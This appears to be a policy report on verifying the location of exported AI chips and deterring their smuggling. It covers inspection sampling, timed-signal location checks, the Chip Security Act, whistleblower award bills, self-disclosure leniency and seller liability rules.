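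The formula works only if the inspector can recognise the right chip, and smugglers can prevent that. They can borrow chips from another site for the day, which inspectors can counter by visiting related sites at the same time. They can also move labels onto other machines, as prosecutors say the conspirators did with the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* also describes the use of non-working replica servers to pass inspections. An inspector who relies on labels would find nothing missing, however large the sample. Inspectors can address this by switching on the sampled machines and having each chip sign a random number with its secret key. Borrowing chips and relabelling machines both take time to prepare, so a week's notice may be enough to defeat the inspection.

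Honest operators will also have chips missing from their data centres. If 1% of the chips are away for repair on a typical day, a sample of 150 will include at least one of them 78% of the time. A missing chip is therefore a reason to ask for its repair record, and it is evidence of diversion only if nobody can produce one.

### Choosing whom to visit

Game theorists studied inspections in the 1960s to help design arms control agreements. In the simplest version, a firm chooses whether to cheat and an agency chooses whether to inspect. The firm will cheat if it expects no inspection. If the agency always inspects, the firm complies, so the agency finds nothing and is tempted to save money by skipping inspections. In the stable outcome, the agency inspects at random, just often enough to make cheating unprofitable. For the reseller weighing a $30 million gain against a $200 million fine, that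 again means a 15% chance of inspection, assuming that an inspection always finds the problem and the firm always pays.

In this model a higher fine doesn't necessarily reduce cheating, because the agency responds by inspecting less. If an inspection costs $50,000 and catching a diversion is worth $5 million to the agency, it will keep inspecting only while at least one firm in a hundred cheats. An agency can do better by publicly committing to an inspection rate and keeping to it even in years when it finds nothing.

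Inspections deter much less when they follow a fixed rota. Suppose an agency can visit 20 of 100 data centres each year. If it takes them in turn, the operators of the other 80 know they won't be inspected that year. If it picks the 20 at random, all 100 face a 20% chance of inspection, which is enough to deter a firm that could gain $30 million by misreporting.

Visiting high-risk sites more often reduces the number of visits needed further. Suppose 20 of the sites could each gain $100 million from diversion and the other 80 could each gain $10 million, with the same fine. Deterring diversion would take a 50% chance of a visit each year at sites in the first group and a 5% chance at sites in the second, or 14 visits a year in total. Spreading visits evenly would take 50. The agency should still visit low-risk sites sometimes, because smugglers would otherwise move their chips there.

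The agency also needs enough inspectors. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar (2026) judges that even the $450 million requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap in its resources. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit private auditors to do some of the work.

Private auditors have their own incentive problem if the firm they inspect chooses and pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a randomly chosen group of factories, the auditors were assigned by lottery, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met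 the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. A chip register that uses private auditors should adopt the same rules.

### Timing a signal

Location verification means confirming that a chip is at its recorded location. Besides inspection, the main candidate is a timed signal, often called a ping. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

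The operator of the system sets up a landmark server in a known place, such as Singapore. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that this particular chip replied and that nobody prepared the answer in advance.

The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometres. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometres of Singapore. Sanya, at the southern end of China's Hainan island, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even a signal travelling through the air at the speed of light would need more than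 13 milliseconds.

Using several landmarks narrows down the location, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports the bill, describes pings to a dozen or more servers in different places. The time a chip takes to sign also adds to the delay, so a chip that signs slowly gets a larger circle.

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because a smuggler can add delay but can't remove it. A smuggler therefore can't make a chip in Shenzhen look nearer to Singapore than it is. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, because internet traffic may have been heavy or taken a roundabout route. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes many false alarms. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on an online forum, proposes measuring congestion during each check instead of allowing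 a fixed amount for it.

Timed signals can easily distinguish a chip in Malaysia or Singapore, where many of the alleged diversion routes begin, from one in China. This is harder in northern Vietnam, because Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. A chip's reply to a server in Hanoi would have to arrive within about 2 milliseconds to rule out China.

Wherever a chip is, the signal can't show who is using it, so it won't reveal that a Chinese company is renting one in Johor. It also can't reach a chip in a crate, and Avellar notes that it offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing. American officials have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they think smugglers may divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

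Smugglers can also disconnect a chip from the internet and still use it to train models on a private network. The system therefore has to treat it as a reason to investigate when a chip hasn't responded for a long time. Otherwise, the firms with the most to hide can avoid scrutiny by keeping their chips offline.

### Can a smuggler fake the reply?

Using a small computer in Singapore to forward the question to a chip in Shenzhen would not make the chip appear to be in Singapore. Only the chip can sign the number, so the message still has to travel to Shenzhen and back.

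To beat the system, a smuggler would need to extract the secret key and put a copy in the Singapore computer. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could do this. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by its key. Their prototype recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Telling a million chips apart would be much harder, especially if someone were trying to imitate one of them.

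Signals that can be faked can still be useful if faking them costs more than it earns. The reseller in the invented example could buy 2,500 chips at $40,000 each with $100 million, and the extra profit of $30 million is $12,000 a chip. If extracting a key costs $15,000 a chip, the trade loses money. If a laboratory learns to do it for $500, the system will stop only amateurs. The cost probably falls with practice, so regulators would need to update the protection and keep making some visits.

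According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, satellite positioning is more precise than a check based on signal delay, but easier to fake. A satellite receiver relies on faint radio signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate, and it works badly inside a data centre. Enforcing export controls only requires knowing which country a chip is in, so the lower precision of delay-based checks seldom matters.

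### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that does some of this, Fleet Intelligence, which it presented in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. Customers install a program that collects data about the chips' health, integrity and inventory and estimates their location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that Nvidia told Reuters the tool could identify the country a chip is in, but did not say whether this would help against smuggling.

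The location check relies on confidential computing, security features that let a chip prove its identity and settings to a distant computer. Nvidia planned to begin with Blackwell chips, which have the strongest version. It was looking into support for two older generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere (which includes the A100). Hopper was the first generation with full confidential computing. An older chip could still answer a ping, but the reply would be weaker evidence that the right chip had answered.

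Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool, and a smuggler wouldn't choose to install it. But at the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Even a voluntary tool could have some effect once most honest firms use it, because refusing would start to look suspicious.

Another problem is that Nvidia runs the landmark servers and could lose a customer over a bad result. Regulators could avoid relying on Nvidia's judgment by running some landmark servers themselves, or by requiring Nvidia to pass on the raw timings.

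### What the methods cost

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the methods in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The report identified timed signals and physical inspections as the two best ways to verify location. An accompanying cost-benefit analysis found signals more cost-effective, according to CSET's *Export Controls* page. CSET recommends a signal system supplemented by a small number of inspections.

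Signals are cheap because one system can serve every chip. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of 25 top chips. That seems plausible for the servers and software, but it's unlikely to cover the staff who follow up alerts. If a system checks a million chips every week and 0.1% fail for innocent reasons, staff will have a thousand false alerts a week to resolve. An automatic second test would clear many of them, and the rest would need phone calls and a few visits.

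Each inspection takes staff, travel and the host country's cooperation, so costs rise with the number of sites. Avellar would reserve inspections for high-risk exports. A video inspection, in which an auditor directs someone at the site to walk around with a camera, avoids the travel, but it is easier to stage, and a firm could use AI to fake the video. She suggests using signals first and following up anomalies with a video call or a visit.

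A written certification, in which a company declares that it still has all its chips, is the cheapest evidence to collect, but it comes from the same firm whose honesty is in question. Its value depends on what the signer could lose by lying, so it works much better for a large American cloud provider than for a trading company with few assets.

The chip industry has disputed whether location signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, since its chips already have the hardware to communicate. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told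 him they could comply but never put it in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Fleet Intelligence is strong evidence that the basic idea can work, but it doesn't prove that the system would resist a determined attacker.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. It was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the defence bill for fiscal 2027, and that he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed to do so. Negotiators had not yet released the bill's final text, and both chambers still had to pass it and the president to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances looked good.

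Sources told Eastland that the negotiators had made only minimal changes to the chip measures. The most detailed recent wording is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) offered in June. The final version may differ.

Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to study the options and report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. Each data-centre AI chip sent abroad, or transferred within a foreign country, would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo. The department could accept any of the following:

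- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certifications that every chip is accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that the department considers reliable
- timed signals to a trusted landmark server
- another method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

An American company that relies on certifications would have to keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. The department could vary the requirements by region and company, so it could require signals from a new neocloud but accept a signed statement from Microsoft. An earlier version, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The newer text is broader, and some chips might never have to respond to a signal.

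The duty to report diversion has also changed. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an earlier version that would have required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they found a chip away from its licensed location. Under Huizenga's text, the final rule "may" include a reporting duty but doesn't have to. If it did, companies would have to report evidence of tampering to BIS. They would also have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it.

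The new trigger is better than the old one because it covers silence, so a company would gain nothing by choosing not to check. But Congress would leave the most useful part of the system to the department's discretion.

Violating the Act, which has no penalty scale of its own, would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act and carry the same fines and prison terms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary on an earlier draft, criticized that draft for not specifying what would happen to users who faked their signals. Huizenga's text partly addresses this by listing spoofing among the events that a company might have to report.

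Huizenga's text would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips.

The Act does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any physical change to the hardware. The department could also waive the Act's requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its existing powers could not deal with a large enough supply of foreign chips that escape the rules. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

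Chips already abroad would generally be exempt from the requirement until someone moved or sold them again, so the law would do little about those that smugglers have taken to China. It also excludes every chip inside the United States. A safety regulator could use the same methods to check on American data centres, but it would need a separate law to require them.

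## Awards for informants and lighter penalties for self-disclosure

A government can pay people involved in a chip diversion to report it, and it can offer a smaller penalty to a firm that reports itself. Those involved already know about the diversion, whereas inspections and timed signals have to detect it from the outside.

### Who knows about a diversion

Smuggling thousands of servers takes several people. Someone places the order, someone at the shell company signs for it, and others repack the servers, book the freight and move the money. Prosecutors charged three people in the Super Micro case and nine in the Taiwanese case over server exports. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted another group over chips sent through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

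Employees outside the scheme may notice it too. whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) lists compliance staff, logistics workers, resellers and engineers among the people who may hold evidence. The article comes from a law firm that would profit from more informants. Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026) also mentions business partners, such as distributors and agents, who report a violation after a dispute over commissions or unpaid invoices.

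Suppose ten people know about the invented reseller's diversion and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%. If the prospect of an award doubles each person's chance to 6%, the chance of at least one report rises to 46%. If one in three tips leads to a fine, the chance of punishment rises from about 9% to about 15%, which is just enough to deter the reseller.

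Smugglers can reduce the risk that a helper will report them by hiring relatives or by telling each helper only part of the plan, so that a driver, for example, sees only sealed boxes and has little to report.

### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The United States has no award programme designed for export-control tips. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, pays for tips about sanctions violations, but whistleblower.law points out that cases under the Export Control Reform Act don't fit cleanly within its programme. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, but it covers fraud involving federal money, such as tariff evasion, so it misses most chip smuggling. The Justice Department's pilot programme for corporate whistleblowers accepts reports of export violations, according to The National Law Review's *Reporting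 Technology Import/Export Violations*. It pays informants from the assets that offenders forfeit.

The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (S. 1473) would create a programme at the Commerce Department to reward informants. Anyone could qualify, including foreigners, except federal employees acting as part of their jobs and people on the main US blacklists. The information would have to be new to the department and come from the informant's own knowledge or analysis. To receive an award, the informant would have to submit it under penalty of perjury.

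Because analysis counts, a researcher who traced a shipment through trade records might qualify without having worked for the smuggler. The bill doesn't exclude people who took part in the violation, who usually know the most. But it disqualifies information obtained by committing a crime, and officials would have to decide how that rule applies to a member of a smuggling ring. The bill also doesn't offer immunity, so a broker who expects to go to prison may still keep quiet.

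The department would have 60 days to decide whether a tip is credible and, if it is, to open a formal investigation. That is quick for a government agency, but servers could reach China before the deadline. If the Super Micro charges are right, a huge batch can get there in three weeks.

Employers could not dismiss, demote or harass an informant for reporting. An employer that did would have to reinstate the informant, cover their legal costs and pay double their lost wages with interest. For someone who earned $120,000 a year and spent two years out of work, the doubled wages would come to $480,000 before interest. A US court can impose these penalties on a Californian server company, but it would have trouble collecting from a trading firm in Johor.

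This protection has a gap for employees who report only to their employer. The bill forbids retaliation against a "whistleblower" for reporting to the employer, but defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Commerce Department. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court read a similar definition in securities law literally and denied protection to a man who had complained only to his managers. A cautious employee would therefore report to the department before telling a manager.

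Under the bill, compliance staff and auditors generally could not claim an award for what they learn in those roles. Their employers already pay them to find violations, and a compliance officer who could collect a share of the fine might let a small problem grow. Such staff could still claim an award if they reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to prevent significant financial harm or that the firm was obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days had passed since they told their supervisor or a senior compliance, legal or audit official.

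The first exception suits accounting fraud better than chip smuggling, which harms national security and may make the firm richer. A compliance officer whose firm does not act on their warnings would usually have to wait the 120 days. The private auditors that Avellar wants BIS to accredit would probably face the same limit if they worked for the firms they inspect.

### What an informant could expect

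An informant would receive 10 to 30% of the fine the government actually collects. That is $20 million to $60 million if the reseller pays its $200 million fine in full, but only $0.5 million to $1.5 million if the reseller is a shell company that pays just $5 million.

Suppose a logistics manager earns $100,000 a year and thinks a tip has a one in ten chance of leading to a fine. At the minimum award rate of 10%, the expected award is $2 million if the firm can pay and $50,000 if it is the shell company. That $50,000 is half a year's salary, which is poor compensation for losing a career or making enemies of smugglers. A smuggler with an extra $30 million could offer the manager more to stay silent. Keeping ten people quiet at the solvent firm would be much harder, because matching the expected $2 million for each would cost $20 million.

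Awards are also discretionary under the Senate's text, which provides that the Commerce Secretary "may" pay them. The 10% minimum applies only if the Secretary decides to pay. If the manager thinks there is an even chance of getting nothing, the expected award at the shell company falls to $25,000. Securities law requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pay informants who qualify. In 2006, Congress replaced the tax authority's discretion over informant awards with mandatory awards in large cases.

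Discretion to refuse awards could also create a conflict of interest, because each refusal would leave more money for an underfunded agency. Fines from whistleblower cases would go into a fund that pays the awards and the programme's costs. Once all outstanding awards have been paid, the department could spend what is left on enforcement until the end of the fiscal year.

Another weakness is that the Senate's formula gives the informant 10 to 30% of the fine collected. If customs officers seize $50 million worth of chips from a company that then disappears before paying a fine, the informant gets nothing. Yet seizure may be the best result a tip can achieve, since it keeps the chips out of China. A better formula would include a share of the value of whatever the government seizes.

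Large fines are also rare. BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal year 2025 and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Cadence accounted for $95 million of that. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000, and an informant's award from a penalty of that size would be $25,000 to $75,000.

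### The House version and the bill's prospects

New Jersey congressman Thomas Kean, who sponsors the House bill, H.R. 6322, proposed in June 2026 to add his version of the programme to the annual defence bill. His version differs from the Senate's text in several ways that matter to informants.

| | Senate text, May 2026 | Kean's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is an award mandatory? | No, the Secretary "may" pay | Yes, the Secretary "shall" pay |
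| Smallest fine that earns an award | None | Above $1 million |
| Cases brought by other agencies | Not mentioned | Award possible, at the Secretary's discretion |
| Employees who report only to their employer | Protection doubtful | Explicitly protected |
| Money kept in the fund at year's end | Estimated cost of outstanding awards | $100 million or the pending awards, whichever is greater |

Kean's text is better for someone with evidence against a large company, because it guarantees an award if the fine is large enough. But it would give nothing to an informant in a typical BIS case, where the fine is well below $1 million. The best version would probably combine mandatory awards with a lower threshold.

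The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended H.R. 6322 by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate passed its own bill without objection on 20 May. The House received the Senate bill the next day and held it at the desk without sending it to a committee (CongressDocket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

Neither version was law in early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names three chip bills in the Senate's version of the defence bill, and this one isn't among them. If the programme hasn't passed by the time the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

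### Evidence from other award programmes

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In health care, where informants can often sue for an award under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap suggests that awards encourage employees to report fraud, although health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

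Employees in that study had good reason to want payment, because 82% of those whose names became public said their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or changed their responsibilities.

In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared court districts that differ in how well informants are rewarded under the False Claims Act. They found that stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of them. A larger share also ended in a settlement. If money mainly attracted bad cases, both shares should have fallen.

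Awards may prevent some violations as well as expose them. Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010, with awards of 10 to 30% of the penalties collected. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12 to 22% less likely at companies whose informants could not already earn awards under state laws. They used companies whose informants already could as the comparison group.

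All of this evidence comes from companies that have American employees and enough money to pay fines. It supports awards for tips about chip makers, server builders and large cloud providers. Nobody has shown that awards would work as well for tips about a small broker in South-East Asia, where authorities may be unable to collect the fine and the informant may be in physical danger.

### Weak tips and bypassed managers

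Award programmes attract bad tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. BIS is much smaller. If it received 1,000 tips a year and each took two working days to assess, it would need about nine full-time staff for that alone. The Senate's bill would let the department block people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible, and the threat of a perjury charge should discourage people from making up tips. BIS would still need staff to assess the rest, and it would have to pay for the programme from its existing budget until the first fines arrived.

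Companies also worry that employees will go straight to the government and skip internal channels that could have fixed the problem sooner. The SEC's experience is fairly reassuring. In its annual reports, around three quarters or more of the insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns internally. These figures exclude unsuccessful informants, who may have behaved differently. The SEC encourages internal reporting by treating employees who tell the company first as if they had told the SEC on the same date, provided that they come to the SEC within 120 days. The Senate's bill has no such rule, but a chip register could easily adopt one.

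An informant who earns a percentage of the fine might wait for it to grow. If the reseller diverts a $100 million shipment every month, waiting three months could triple the award. But the Secretary would consider timeliness when setting the amount, and an informant who waits may lose everything to a colleague who reports first. The risk of delay is therefore greatest in small schemes, where only one outsider knows.

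### Why a smaller fine for confessing can work

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the standard argument for rewarding confession in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the reseller has diverted its shipment and faces a 15% chance of a $200 million fine. Keeping quiet costs it $30 million on average. If the government offers a fine slightly below $30 million to any firm that confesses, the reseller pays less on average by confessing.

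The offer hardly weakens deterrence, because a firm that plans to divert chips still expects to lose about $30 million whether it confesses or not. The government saves money because it no longer has to investigate firms that come forward. If 100 firms have broken the rule and 60 confess, the government can keep the same 15% chance of punishment by catching 6 of the remaining 40 instead of 15 of the original 100. A confession can also limit the damage, for example if a firm reports a suspicious buyer while the chips are still in a warehouse.

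Too large a discount would let a firm profit from diverting chips even if it confessed. If the fine after a confession were only $10 million, the reseller could divert the chips, earn its $30 million, confess and keep $20 million. Even a very lenient policy must therefore take away the profit. But if the discount is too small, a guilty firm has no reason to confess.

### What BIS and the Justice Department offer

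Under BIS's 2024 guidelines, if a firm voluntarily reports its own violation (self-disclosure), the starting point for calculating its civil fine is halved. The starting point is then up to half the legal maximum in the most serious cases, and up to half the value of the transaction in others. BIS also promises to deal quickly with disclosures of minor violations, usually with a warning letter or no action. If a firm discovers a significant violation and deliberately doesn't disclose it, BIS counts that against the firm.

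Halving the penalty is not enough to make Kaplow and Shavell's calculating offender confess. The reseller would pay up to $100 million if it confessed, compared with an expected $30 million if it kept quiet. It should confess only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 50%. BIS's offer makes more sense for firms that broke the rules by mistake, which have little profit to protect and want to keep BIS's trust for future licences.

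The Justice Department has offered more in criminal cases. Under its National Security Division's March 2024 policy, a company that disclosed promptly, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could normally expect to avoid both a guilty plea and a criminal fine, though it still had to give up its profits from the violation. The offer was weaker if there were aggravating facts, such as senior managers being involved. A company that disclosed only to BIS did not qualify.

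In May 2024, MilliporeSigma, a biochemical supplier, became the first company the division declined to prosecute under this policy. One of its salespeople had helped an outside buyer order products in the name of a Florida university laboratory, and the buyer sent them to China with false export papers. The company reported this to prosecutors a week after hiring outside lawyers, well before the lawyers finished investigating. The buyer and the salesperson pleaded guilty, and the company paid no criminal fine.

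Disclosure only partly explains why MilliporeSigma was treated more leniently than Cadence, which had to plead guilty. MilliporeSigma was also partly a victim, because its employee had cheated it out of discounts, while Cadence had profited from its unlawful sales. Still, the MilliporeSigma case closely resembles chip diversion because it involved a false buyer, a helpful insider and a shipment to China. A server company in that position would have good reason to call prosecutors early.

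### A race to report

Awards for informants make self-disclosure more attractive by raising the chance that a company that stays silent will be punished. If that chance is 15%, silence costs the reseller $30 million on average, compared with $100 million for disclosure. If awards raise the chance to 60%, silence costs $120 million on average and disclosure becomes cheaper. An increase of that size is possible at a large company with dozens of witnesses but unlikely at a shell company with three. Lighter penalties also give the shell company no reason to disclose, because it will never pay the fine.

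Firms are also under pressure to disclose quickly, because BIS gives credit for a disclosure only if it arrives before the government has learned much the same thing from someone else and begun an inquiry. The Senate's bill would require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible tip. A firm whose employee has just written to BIS might therefore have two months at most to disclose and still get a lighter penalty, and it wouldn't know about the tip.

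The 120-day exception for compliance staff would give firms another deadline, because a compliance officer who has warned a superior about a diversion could seek an award after that period. The Justice Department's Criminal Division adopted the same period in its policy. If an employee complains both internally and to the department, the company can still earn full leniency by reporting itself within 120 days of the internal complaint, even if the employee went to the department first. This gives managers a reason to take such complaints seriously.

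Antitrust law provides the best evidence that a race to confess can work. Since 1993 the Justice Department has given automatic immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation begins. Nathan Miller estimated in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that the policy raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and cut the formation rate by 59%. These figures depend on a model, since nobody can count undetected cartels. A similar rule for chips could offer the best terms to the first of the seller, broker and buyer to report, giving each a reason to distrust the others.

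The two policies can also undermine each other. If a disclosure halves the reseller's $200 million fine, it also halves the informant's award, to between $10 million and $30 million. If prosecutors waive the fine, the informant who prompted the firm to confess may get nothing. Congress could avoid this by basing the award on the fine the firm would have paid without the discount.

### Informants for a wider register

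The Stop Stealing our Chips Act covers only violations of export law, so an engineer who knew that an American developer was hiding 50,000 chips in a domestic data centre could not claim an award under it. Under the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, an award set as a percentage of the fine would be a weak incentive, because 30% of a $10,000 fine is $3,000. An award of 1% of the value of the hidden chips would be $20 million.

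Another pending bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect the engineer's job in some cases. It would cover employees and contractors of AI companies who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to certain dangers, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would help with a chip register only if federal law required the developer to report its chips.

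Under a treaty, the hidden chips might belong to the informant's own government, which could treat the report as treason. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem when he proposed that citizens help police nuclear disarmament, which he called societal verification. He wanted every country to pass a law that made reporting violations a right and a duty. A government that planned to cheat could ignore such a law, so informants would also need a safe way to contact foreign inspectors and somewhere to live afterwards.

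## Who is liable when a chip is diverted or a record is false

A smuggler's shell company may be gone by the time an informant or inspector exposes it, but the firm that sold it the chips usually still exists and can pay. Holding that firm liable gives it a reason to choose its buyers carefully, but some forms of liability also give it a reason not to find out what those buyers do with the chips.

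### Three rules for the seller

Under a knowledge rule, a seller pays only if it knew its customer would divert the chips. Under a negligence rule, it pays if it checked the customer less carefully than a reasonable seller would have. Under strict liability, it pays for every diversion, no matter how careful it was.

Suppose a server builder sells one shipment a year to each of 100 buyers, at a price of $100 million and a profit of $10 million per shipment. Twenty of the buyers plan to divert the chips. A thorough check costs $200,000 a buyer and would expose 15 of the 20, whose orders the builder would then refuse. Checking everyone would cost $20 million in fees and $150 million in lost profit. Investigators discover 15% of diversions, and the fine for each one discovered is $200 million.

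| Rule | Yearly cost without checks | Yearly cost with checks | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nothing | $170 million | Not checking |
| Negligence | $600 million in fines | $170 million | Checking |
| Strict liability | $600 million in fines | $320 million, of which $150 million is fines | Checking |

When liability depends on knowledge, the builder's cheapest policy is not to find out where its shipments go. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, calls this the "head-in-the-sand" approach. The builder doesn't have to lie to anyone, and 20 shipments are diverted instead of 5.

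Under a negligence rule, the builder has to check buyers only as carefully as courts require. If judges accept a signed form from the buyer, the builder will collect signed forms. The builder can also keep selling in markets with many smugglers. In a country where 80 of 100 buyers were smugglers, the same check would catch 60 of them and miss 20. Under negligence, the builder would earn $400 million on its 40 remaining sales, minus the $20 million in fees, and owe no fines. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $600 million in fines for the 20 diversions it missed, so it would stop selling there.

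Strict liability also lets the seller use its knowledge of its own business to decide which checks are worthwhile, so a court doesn't have to. But it can punish a seller for a fraud that nobody could have spotted, and it has little effect on a seller with no assets.

False records need a mixture of these rules. A firm can count its own chips, so it makes sense to hold it strictly liable for errors in the records of its own stock, with small fines for honest mistakes. It has less control over what its buyers tell it. If a reseller copies a buyer's false address into the register, under a negligence rule it would be liable only if it should have noticed, for instance because the address was a flat.

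### Which firms can stop a diversion

Reinier Kraakman, a law professor, studied when the law should punish one firm for another's wrongdoing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term gatekeeper liability for holding private parties responsible when they could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate. On his analysis, it works best under four conditions:

- ordinary penalties can't deter the wrongdoers, and the misconduct is serious
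- the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct
- the gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier
- the law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Chip diversion clearly meets the first two conditions, because shell companies escape fines and a seller that refuses a smuggler's order loses money. Firms differ much more in how reliably they can stop a diversion and how much it costs them to detect one.

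Chip makers do well on reliability, because a smuggler whom both Nvidia and AMD refuse has to buy from someone further down the chain. Chip makers can't see those later sales, but they could learn more by reserving a contractual right to inspect a buyer's data centre and requiring resellers to pass this condition on. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators in other industries already make companies inspect their business partners in this way, and punish them if necessary. Van Loo warns that badly designed duties of this kind give private firms power without accountability, which is a concern when one company supplies most of a market.

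Server builders know more about the final site because they deliver, install and repair the machines. Their engineers should notice if a site lacks the electricity to run the servers it ordered. But several builders compete, so a buyer refused by one can try another. Liability would have to cover all the large builders to be reliable, and also reach insiders like those accused by prosecutors in the Super Micro case.

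Small distributors are the least suitable parties to hold liable. They may know the buyer personally, but a smuggler can easily replace an honest distributor or set up its own, and a duty to check customers is no use when the distributor is part of the scheme. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes how a Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. The network used straw purchasers and relabelled the chips with an invented brand.

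Foundries are well placed to stop a forbidden designer from having AI chips made through a front company. Very few foundries can make advanced chips, so a designer they refuse has almost nowhere else to go. But a foundry can't tell where an Nvidia chip will be a year after it leaves the factory.

Having several gatekeepers doesn't guarantee that one of them will act. Tuch notes that gatekeepers depend on their clients for money and that gaps can open between them. The chip maker may see that an order is far too large for a new company, while the server builder sees that the building is half empty, and neither fact alone may look suspicious enough to act on. Tuch suggests encouraging gatekeepers in the same deal to pool what they know.

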